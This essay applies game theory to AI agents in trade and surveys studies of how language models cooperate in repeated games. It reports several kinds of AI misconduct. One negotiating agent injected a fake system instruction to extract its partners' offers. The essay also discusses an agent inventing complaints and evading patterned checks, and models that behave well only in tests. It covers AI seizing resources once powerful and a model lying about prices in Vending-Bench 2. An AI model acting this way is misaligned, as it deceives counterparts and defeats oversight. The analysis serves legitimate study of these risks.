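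Contracts raised the total payoff but did not always divide it evenly. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that didn't reason first averaged 1.14 on the scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. An agent that can predict which terms its partner will accept could use a contract to take the larger share without breaking it.

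Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing. The experiment also enforced every contract automatically, whereas in the weekly order someone would first have to establish whether the goods were fresh.

### When punishment deters

A wholesaler who plays grim trigger can make the agent lose an expected 52 points for a gain of 7. But this threat works only if the wholesaler detects the cheating, carries out the punishment, and the agent cares about the loss. Let d be the chance of detection, e the chance that the wholesaler then acts, and w the weight the agent gives to the later loss, where 1 means full weight. If the agent learns at once whether the wholesaler has caught it, the threat deters it when

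d · e · w > 7/52, or about 13%.

Suppose the wholesaler detects half of all invented complaints and punishes half of those it detects. Multiplying these two chances by the weight the agent gives the loss yields 25% at full weight, so the agent pays in full. At half weight the result is 12.5%, and the agent cheats. The chance that the wholesaler punishes a complaint it knows is invented could be well below 100%, since players in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment carried out only half of their threats. GPT-5.2 made most of those threats.

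An agent can use an opponent model to lower its chance of being caught. If the wholesaler checks complaints about milk but never about bread, an agent that has noticed this will invent complaints about bread. The wholesaler may check half of all complaints and still catch none of the invented ones. Random checks avoid this problem because the agent can't predict which complaints the wholesaler will choose. By checking 14% of complaints at random, and always acting on what it finds, the wholesaler could deter an agent that gives the loss full weight. But the checks have to be accurate, because the agent gains less by being honest if the wholesaler often punishes genuine complaints too.

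Whether the agent cares about the loss depends partly on who bears it. The shop could shut down the agent that cheated and start another copy. This would deter an agent that wanted to keep running, but not one that only wanted the shop to make money, since the new copy would continue the same work. A developer could also retrain the model or withdraw it. Retraining can stop the cheating even if it deters no model, because it changes what later copies do. It deters a model only if that model can foresee the change and wants to avoid it.

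A developer that expects to lose sales or pay a fine if its models misbehave has a reason to test them and train them to be honest, even if the models don't care what happens to the company. Suppose a developer shelves the release of a model because some copies went beyond their authorised scope in internal tests. The developer bears the cost of the delay, but those copies lose something only if they wanted the release to go ahead. A model that did want this would have a reason to behave well in tests, but not necessarily after its release.

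### When partners can walk away

A negotiator can punish harsh terms immediately by refusing the deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in the style of Axelrod's, for which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then negotiated with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and was reminded that it could walk away.

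Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but took a smaller share of each, while dominant agents took a larger share. An agent that takes 70% of the gain from each deal must complete more than about 71% as many deals as an agent that takes half to come out ahead. The researchers' press release on the final study, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness (GlobeNewswire, 2026). Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to earn much.

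Another agent, "Inject+Voss", exploited its partners by sending them what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from the opening one to the last, and assuring them that it wouldn't see the answer. This gave it a nearly perfect model of what they would accept, which it used to press for better terms. In the results that Vaccaro and colleagues first reported, it claimed more value than any other agent, but its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. Each negotiation was a separate encounter, so its partners could not punish the trick in a later one. A person would also be less likely to fall for it.

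Before each negotiation, the overall winner assessed what the other side might want and set a walk-away point. It reached agreement 81% of the time, claimed more value than 93% of agents, and still earned some of the highest ratings from its partners. Modelling the other side helped this agent get good terms without driving partners away.

A threat to walk away is weak when the side making it has nowhere else to go. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautioned that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may stay however badly the other treats it.

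### When one side can replace the other

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested how people use this kind of power. Students in Germany played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups where one central player faced two partners separately. Each side earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. In some groups, the central player could replace one of the partners with a third, held in reserve, after every ten rounds. The replaced partner earned nothing for at least the next ten rounds.

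Hilbe and colleagues counted central players as extortionate if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Only one of the 17 central players without the power to replace partners met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it. Among those 29, the results per interaction were:

| | Extortionate central players | Other central players |
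|---|---|---|
| Central player's earnings | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Partners' earnings | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Central player's cooperation | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Partners' cooperation | 59.2% | 51.9% |

Partners had good reason to give in, because those who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of losing their place at each decision, compared with 17% for those who cooperated more. A few partners tried to resist an extortionate player, but most of them soon lost their places. In the earlier experiments with extortionate programs, people who resisted could punish the program for its unfairness, but here the central player could replace them.

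The extortionate players still earned less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have earned them. They did better than the other central players partly because the other players' groups cooperated only about half the time. The central players also chose their own strategies, so those who extorted may have differed from the rest in other ways. Of the 29 central players, 16 did not extort, although they could also have replaced their partners.

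A shop that can choose among many wholesalers has similar power over one that depends on its orders. An agent with a good opponent model could work out how dependent each wholesaler is and offer the most dependent ones the worst terms. Language models may not always do this. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four of them with human negotiators, including in six situations with unequal power. People adjusted to the situation, whereas the models tended to make extreme offers however strong or weak their position was. Such a model would not press a dependent wholesaler harder than others, but it might demand too much from one that the shop can't do without.

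### When one side no longer needs the other

An agent has less to fear from retaliation as its alternatives improve. In the weekly order, the agent earns 17 points a week once the wholesaler stops cooperating. Suppose the shop finds other suppliers, so that the agent would earn more than this after a breakdown. The gain from cheating once is still 7 points, and the continuation probability is still 0.8, but the expected loss shrinks:

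| Agent's weekly points after a breakdown | Expected loss from cheating | Continuation probability needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 52 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 28 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 29 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

The threat of a breakdown no longer deters the agent once its alternative is worth more than 28.25 points a week. The agent still prefers to keep the wholesaler's cooperation, but not by enough to give up the 7 extra points. If the agent's alternative is worth 29 points and the wholesaler's is no better than before, the wholesaler would lose 13 points a week in a breakdown, while the agent would lose only 1.

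Cooperation can fail even before the balance of power changes. If both sides know that the shop will have its own supply from week 20 onwards and will no longer need the wholesaler, they can expect cooperation to end by then, and backward induction gives each a reason to defect earlier. An uncertain date weakens cooperation less. If the shop has a 10% chance of becoming independent each week, the agent's expected loss from cheating now falls from 52 points to about 33, still far more than 7.

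A wholesaler that expects to lose its leverage could ask for a deposit while the agent still needs its goods. If the agent would forfeit 8 points by inventing a complaint, cheating would leave it with 29 points that week instead of the 30 it would get by paying in full. The deposit would work even if the agent no longer needed the wholesaler. But somebody has to hold the deposit and judge the complaint, and the agent must be unable to take the money back by force or fraud.

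### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply game theory to conflict between people and AI systems in general. They argue that current law is likely to trap the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's dominant strategy is to destroy the other or permanently take away its power, although the conflict would harm both.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. AI systems and people could then make many small trades that benefit both. This would replace a single decision about whether to attack with a long series of dealings, in which each side would have future trade to lose. An earlier abstract of the paper argues that a right not to suffer needless harm, which some animals have, would have little effect on the risk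 of conflict. Such a right might protect an AI system, but it would not give the two sides anything to trade.

People's promise not to shut down a useful AI system is worth little if the system can't enforce it. If courts upheld such promises, the system would have less reason to strike first.

One objection is that the victim of an attack, unlike the victim of an underpayment, may be unable to retaliate. In the weekly order, honest dealing is worth 150 points to the agent. Suppose it could try to seize everything in the wholesaler's warehouse, with a 50% chance of success, and would end up with nothing if it failed. It would gain by trying if the contents were worth more than 300 points. At a 90% chance of success, contents worth 167 points would be enough. Legal rights can raise these thresholds by making continued trade more valuable, but the agent's growing power lowers them.

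Trade might also become less valuable to an AI system as it improves. The system could still gain a little by trading with people, even if it were better at every task, because each side can specialise in the work where its relative advantage is greatest. But it could gain more by attacking people and taking the land and energy they use. Property rights could make an attack worthwhile sooner by letting AI systems build up wealth and depend less on people.

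Someone must also enforce the rights. While people control the courts and the police, they can punish an AI system that breaks a contract, but they can also repeal its rights. If AI systems became too powerful for people to punish, a court order would no longer restrain them. The proposal therefore seems most useful while each side can still hurt the other and benefit from the other's work.

Courts would also have to decide which AI system had signed a contract. If a system can pass its money to another copy and start again under a new name, it loses no money when a court rules against the old copy. This is less of a problem with a purchasing agent that acts for a shop, because the wholesaler can sue the shop.

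## What language models do in repeated games

An agent that wanted only points would defect against partners who never retaliate and cooperate with most of the rest. A purchasing agent built on a language model may do neither, because its choices depend on the text it learned from, its developer's training and the shop's instructions, which may not lead it to the highest-scoring strategy. Its choices also depend on the game. GPT-5.2 defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, but it opened with cooperation in about nine out of ten of its repeated games with people.

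### How much models cooperate

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, most of which lasted ten rounds, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The models knew the number of rounds and could see the full history. The options had neutral letters as labels, so the wording did not identify either one as cooperation.

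Nine of the larger models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, and met each program once per game. The other 16, most of them small and cheap, also played one another. The table gives the percentage of the time that five of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation games:

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
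|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest. Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, nearly always cooperating after a partner had cooperated and nearly always defecting after a partner had defected. Its overall rate therefore depends on its partners as well as its strategy, and the same strategy could produce a rate anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100%. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated with any partner.

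Affonso concludes that knowing a model's developer helps more in predicting how often it cooperates than knowing its size, reasoning ability or generation. The four larger Claude models fit this conclusion, all cooperating between 69% and 71.5% of the time. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso gives only averages and ranges for each developer, without a formal test. Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variation in the published rates for the 25 models. Sorting the same models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average, so some of the pattern could be chance.

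Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, 30 percentage points less than its larger models. The two groups faced different partners, so this doesn't necessarily mean that more capable models are more cooperative. In the rounds that Affonso used to measure reciprocity, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's partners. Some of that difference will be because the partners were responding to the models' own behaviour.

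Comparisons between successive small models are fairer, because those models faced similar partners. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI's models did not all become less cooperative, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A shop that upgraded its purchasing agent could therefore find the new version treating the same wholesalers quite differently.

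Affonso's paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its numbers conflict. It reports 54,560 trials for one of its two sets of experiments but a total of 51,906 for both.

### Playing a partner who never retaliates

Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over ten rounds, simplified versions of three of these models' strategies would earn:

| Strategy | Model it resembles | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
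|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Grim trigger until round 10, then defect | Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| Always defect | GPT-5 Nano | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Best response to each partner | – | 50 | 32 | 10 |

The larger Claude models cooperated in every round with the program that always cooperates, so each gave up 20 points it could have gained by defecting. Each played that program only once in the standard game, so this result rests on ten choices per model. It also doesn't show that the models would cooperate with a partner they knew would never retaliate, because they never defected and so couldn't tell this program from one playing grim trigger.

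A model that always defects would take the full 50 points from this partner, but without recognising what kind of partner it had. It would also defect against tit-for-tat, earning 14 points instead of 32. None of the patterns Affonso singles out resembles the behaviour of the well-informed buyer in the earlier examples, who cheats only the wholesalers that never retaliate. The least expected result came from Meta's Llama 3.3, which cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22.2% of the time) than after its partner had cooperated (14.3%). A partner that noticed this would have a reason to defect more.

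### The chance of another round

Pal and colleagues found that their five models mostly ignored or only partly followed changes in the chance of another round. They also worked out each model's strategy by asking what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. In the prompt, they used the same four payoffs as Affonso's standard game, labelled the options L and R, and told the models only that there would be several rounds.

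After mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated again, so none would have defected to test whether its partner would retaliate. They differed in what they did after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. GPT-4o always defected again, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 49 times out of 50, GPT-5 23 times, Llama 3.3 once and Claude Sonnet 4 never. After accidentally underpaying a wholesaler, some of these models would apparently keep underpaying and others would return to full payment.

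Ignoring the chance of another round is not always a mistake. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The highest stopping probability Pal and colleagues used was 50%, so δ never fell below 0.5. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger at every value they tried, and two players using it would have been in equilibrium each time.

Claude Sonnet 4's strategy was easier to exploit. It defected after a partner had taken advantage of it but cooperated again after a round of mutual defection. A partner that always defects would therefore earn 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. If the game never ended, this would average 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. But any chance of an early end favours the defector, because the 5 points come first. With a 10% chance of stopping after each round, the partner could expect about 31.1 points in total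 from always defecting and 30 from cooperating.

The models responded more consistently to the payoffs. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues kept the payoff for mutual cooperation at 10 points and raised both the extra gain from defecting and the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to 10. If both equal x, the threshold for δ is x/10, so cooperation becomes steadily harder to sustain as x rises. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o became less forgiving as x rose, and GPT-5 came close to constant defection at the highest values. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy until x reached 10, when mutual cooperation paid no more than mutual defection.

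### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had their five models play one another and copies of themselves for ten rounds. When told there would be at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated throughout. When told there would be exactly ten, four still cooperated throughout, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

GPT-5 did this even against a copy of itself, so its play shows no sign of further backward induction, which would have led it to defect in earlier rounds too. It benefited from this in this game, since the two copies earned 28 points each, while ten rounds of mutual defection would have earned them 10 each.

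In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro made the same kind of switch, cooperating in 54% of games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Affonso compares this to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a calculating player builds a reputation for reciprocity and exploits it near the end. The Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation until round 9 and then about defection, which fits this reading. But a model could also cooperate out of habit for nine rounds and then notice that the game was about to end. The choices alone are not enough to tell whether a model planned to defect from round 1 or decided to in round 10.

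Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, while people in similar experiments typically cooperate in 10% to 20%. Many of the programs it faced were defecting by then, and it rarely cooperated after a defection, so many of its own defections were probably responses to theirs rather than betrayals of cooperative partners. Its cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, so it seems to have treated the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not have applied backward induction. By contrast, the cooperation rate of another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, fell by almost half in the final round.

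### What models write about their opponents

An agent's choices don't reveal whether it used an opponent model. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for more direct evidence by asking language models to explain each move before making it, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments in which the models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another and against ten classic strategies. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well became more common. The prompts included the payoffs, the chance that the game would stop after each round, the history with the current partner and an instruction to maximise total score.

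There were nearly 32,000 explanations, and two language models sorted a random tenth of them. By their count, the OpenAI and Google models reasoned about the opponent in about three quarters of cases. However, one sorting model counted an explanation only if it included a guess about the opponent's strategy, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", while the other accepted any reason that referred to the opponent's past moves, even simply copying them.

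The next table shows how often the players cooperated, with the number of explanations in brackets:

| Player and chance of stopping | Explanation models the opponent | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 10% | 83% (198) | 94% (17) |
| Google, 25% | 74% (57) | 100% (13) |
| Google, 75% | 2% (44) | 0% (103) |
| OpenAI, 10% | 86% (216) | 100% (27) |
| OpenAI, 25% | 96% (270) | 100% (44) |
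| OpenAI, 75% | 100% (1) | 100% (10) |

In the longer games, the models cooperated less when they reasoned about the opponent, but the reasoning may not have caused them to defect. There are no past moves to reason about in the first round, so a model that usually opens with cooperation would show the same pattern even if its reasoning had no effect.

Comparing only moves after the first round avoids this problem. When an opponent had just defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time if they reasoned about the opponent and never if they did not, though there were only about 23 cases without such reasoning. Google's models retaliated 96.6% of the time with it and 84.9% without it. Much of the defection that accompanied opponent modelling was therefore retaliation.

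When the chance of stopping was 75%, Google's model reasoned about its opponent in only 30% of the sampled explanations and cooperated in 2.2% of all its moves. Such low cooperation makes sense because the chance of another round, δ, was 0.25, half the minimum needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. GPT-4o mini still cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared from the tournament by the third phase.

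Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' reasoning shaped their moves, though the explanations may describe choices the models would have made anyway. Their most persuasive example is an error by Google's Gemini. With a 75% chance of stopping after each round, a game lasts 1.33 rounds on average, but Gemini once calculated an average of four and cooperated to protect its later points. In the sorted sample from that tournament, this was the only time Gemini mentioned the game's length and still cooperated. One case is weak evidence, but this one is hard to explain if the written calculation had no influence.

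Another explanation describes almost exactly the purchasing agent's problem. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, Gemini wrote that its opponent was either an unconditional cooperator or a player like tit-for-tat. It concluded that it would lose more points from the likely retaliation than it would gain by defecting, so it cooperated. The opponent was actually playing win-stay lose-shift, and would have alternated between cooperating and defecting if Gemini had defected from then on. Because each match in that tournament had a 25% chance of ending after every round, constant defection would have earned an expected 13.1 points, compared with 12 for cooperation. Cooperating was sensible given the strategies Gemini had considered, but it would have had reason to defect if it had modelled its opponent more accurately.

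Gemini took advantage of a program that alternated between cooperation and defection regardless of what its partner did. It described the pattern and defected, which is the best response to a partner who doesn't react. The tournament had no program that always cooperated, so there were few other chances to see selective defection.

The tournaments also included a simple program that explicitly modeled its opponent. It used Bayes' rule to estimate which of four strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect) its partner was playing, then played the best response to the most likely one. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of stopping, the number of players using the program grew from 2 of 24 to 7, a larger increase than for any other strategy. In the last tournament, where it played against three language models, it cooperated 99.6% of the time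 after mutual cooperation and only 3.6% of the time after a partner had betrayed it. Much of its success there came from continuing to cooperate with cooperators. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the rankings could partly reflect luck.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Many newer models work through a problem in steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests how this affects cooperation. It starts with GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game with four players, where contributions are doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to reason in 15 steps first.

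They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the number of times each cooperated in 100 trials was:

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

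Reasoning reduced cooperation in every family, though only slightly in Claude, and DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated even without it. Defection is the dominant choice in a single round, and a model that compares the payoffs carefully will tend to notice this. The result shows that these models became better at choosing the option with the higher payoff in a single round, or gave that payoff more weight, but not what they would do if they expected retaliation.

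Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But GPT-4o gradually cut its contributions, and every member ended up with less than the members of an all-GPT-4o group would have earned. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%.

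The models weren't told that they were in a repeated game, so this result may not show that reasoning is harmful in repeated dealings. Li and Shirado told them only that future interactions were uncertain, then showed them the result of the previous round, to keep them from relying on training data about repeated games. This also gave o1 little basis for weighing the points it would lose later. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, similarly reports that reasoning models tend to become free-riders in public goods games.

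In Affonso's games, where the models were told they would play the same partner for a fixed number of rounds, reasoning made much less difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%). The contrast fits the theory, because thinking ahead in a repeated game can give a model reasons to cooperate as well as reasons to defect. But the experiments used different models and games, so the number of rounds may not fully explain the contrast.

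### When a longer record lowers cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that language models often cooperate less when they can see more of the past, although a longer record should help an agent build a better model of its opponent. They had seven open models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds in four games, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. The models were told to aim for long-term reward and to reason in writing before each choice, and they knew there was a 99% chance of another round.

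A longer record reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Gemma 3 cooperated 51.2% of the time with a record of 2 past rounds and 9.5% with a record of 80. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75.4% to 4.0%. The effect was much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma, the game that most resembles the weekly order. Five of the seven models stayed at or very near 100% whenever the record included at least one past round. Of the other two, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 92.1% to 20.6% and Mistral 7B from 96.9% to 85.3%.

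To test whether the record's length or its contents had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the models had been reacting to old defections in the record. They also paired a model that saw 2 rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less than the one that saw 2.

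Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the game where reasoning affected Llama 3.3 most, with 80 rounds visible, the model cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it had to reason first. The models' explanations suggest why, since those that kept cooperating wrote more about the long run, while the others wrote more about past rounds and the risks of trusting.

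To test whether attention to future rounds sustains cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on forward-looking explanations, all from the public goods game. In the trust game, with 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate then rose from 34.8% to 100%. This supports the idea, but the training may also have simply taught the model to cooperate, since 98% of the explanations ended in a cooperative choice.

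The finding matches Tewolde and colleagues' observation that models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, though the two studies share some researchers. It also shows that a model can use extra information about its partner badly. An AI purchasing agent with a complete file on a wholesaler might keep punishing a late delivery that a human buyer would have forgotten.

### How much depends on the instructions

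Adding one sentence to a prompt can sharply change a model's strategy. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the basic prompt already said that a player's final reward was its total points. When they added an instruction to maximise its own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting all or nearly all the time. The instruction did not change the payoffs, and constant defection is a poor way to maximise points against a partner who retaliates. An instruction to exploit the other player made all five models defect constantly, except that two of them sometimes cooperated in the first round.

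Similar instructions did not have this effect in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. The models there were also told to maximise their scores, but when the chance of stopping was 10%, the newer ones cooperated in at least 84% of their moves. They wrote an explanation before every move, whereas Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer. Working through the consequences may have steered them away from constant defection, which would have lowered their scores, but the two studies also tested different models.

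The results for Llama 3.3 show how much the set-up matters. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and Liu and colleagues found that it cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's experiment, the same model cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated. Affonso averaged over ten games and the others used different prompts, which may explain the gap. Any figure for how cooperative a model is should therefore come with a description of the test.

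The models were also trained on writing about these games. Neutral labels such as L and R hide the game's name but not its structure or its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are the ones researchers usually use. In the explanation with the mistaken calculation, Gemini wrote that tit-for-tat had proved highly effective in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A model that cooperates because it was trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments may not cooperate in a dispute over an invoice, where nothing points to that research. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance of the game ending and added unfamiliar opponents to make memorized strategies less useful, but their prompt still described the standard game.

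Most of the partners in these experiments were programs or other language models, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would treat a person who can complain, bargain or leave. Many of the models are also small or old. Affonso tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only against fixed programs.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 tests newer models in a more realistic kind of trade. In it, Claude Opus 5.5 lied about a competitor's price when instructed to make as much money as possible. Opus 4.6, from the same family, cooperated more than any other model in Affonso's games. The difference could come from changes between the two versions, the instruction to make money, or the setting, since giving a false price in an email is very different from choosing between two lettered options. Separating these explanations would require running the same model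 in both tests and changing only the instruction.
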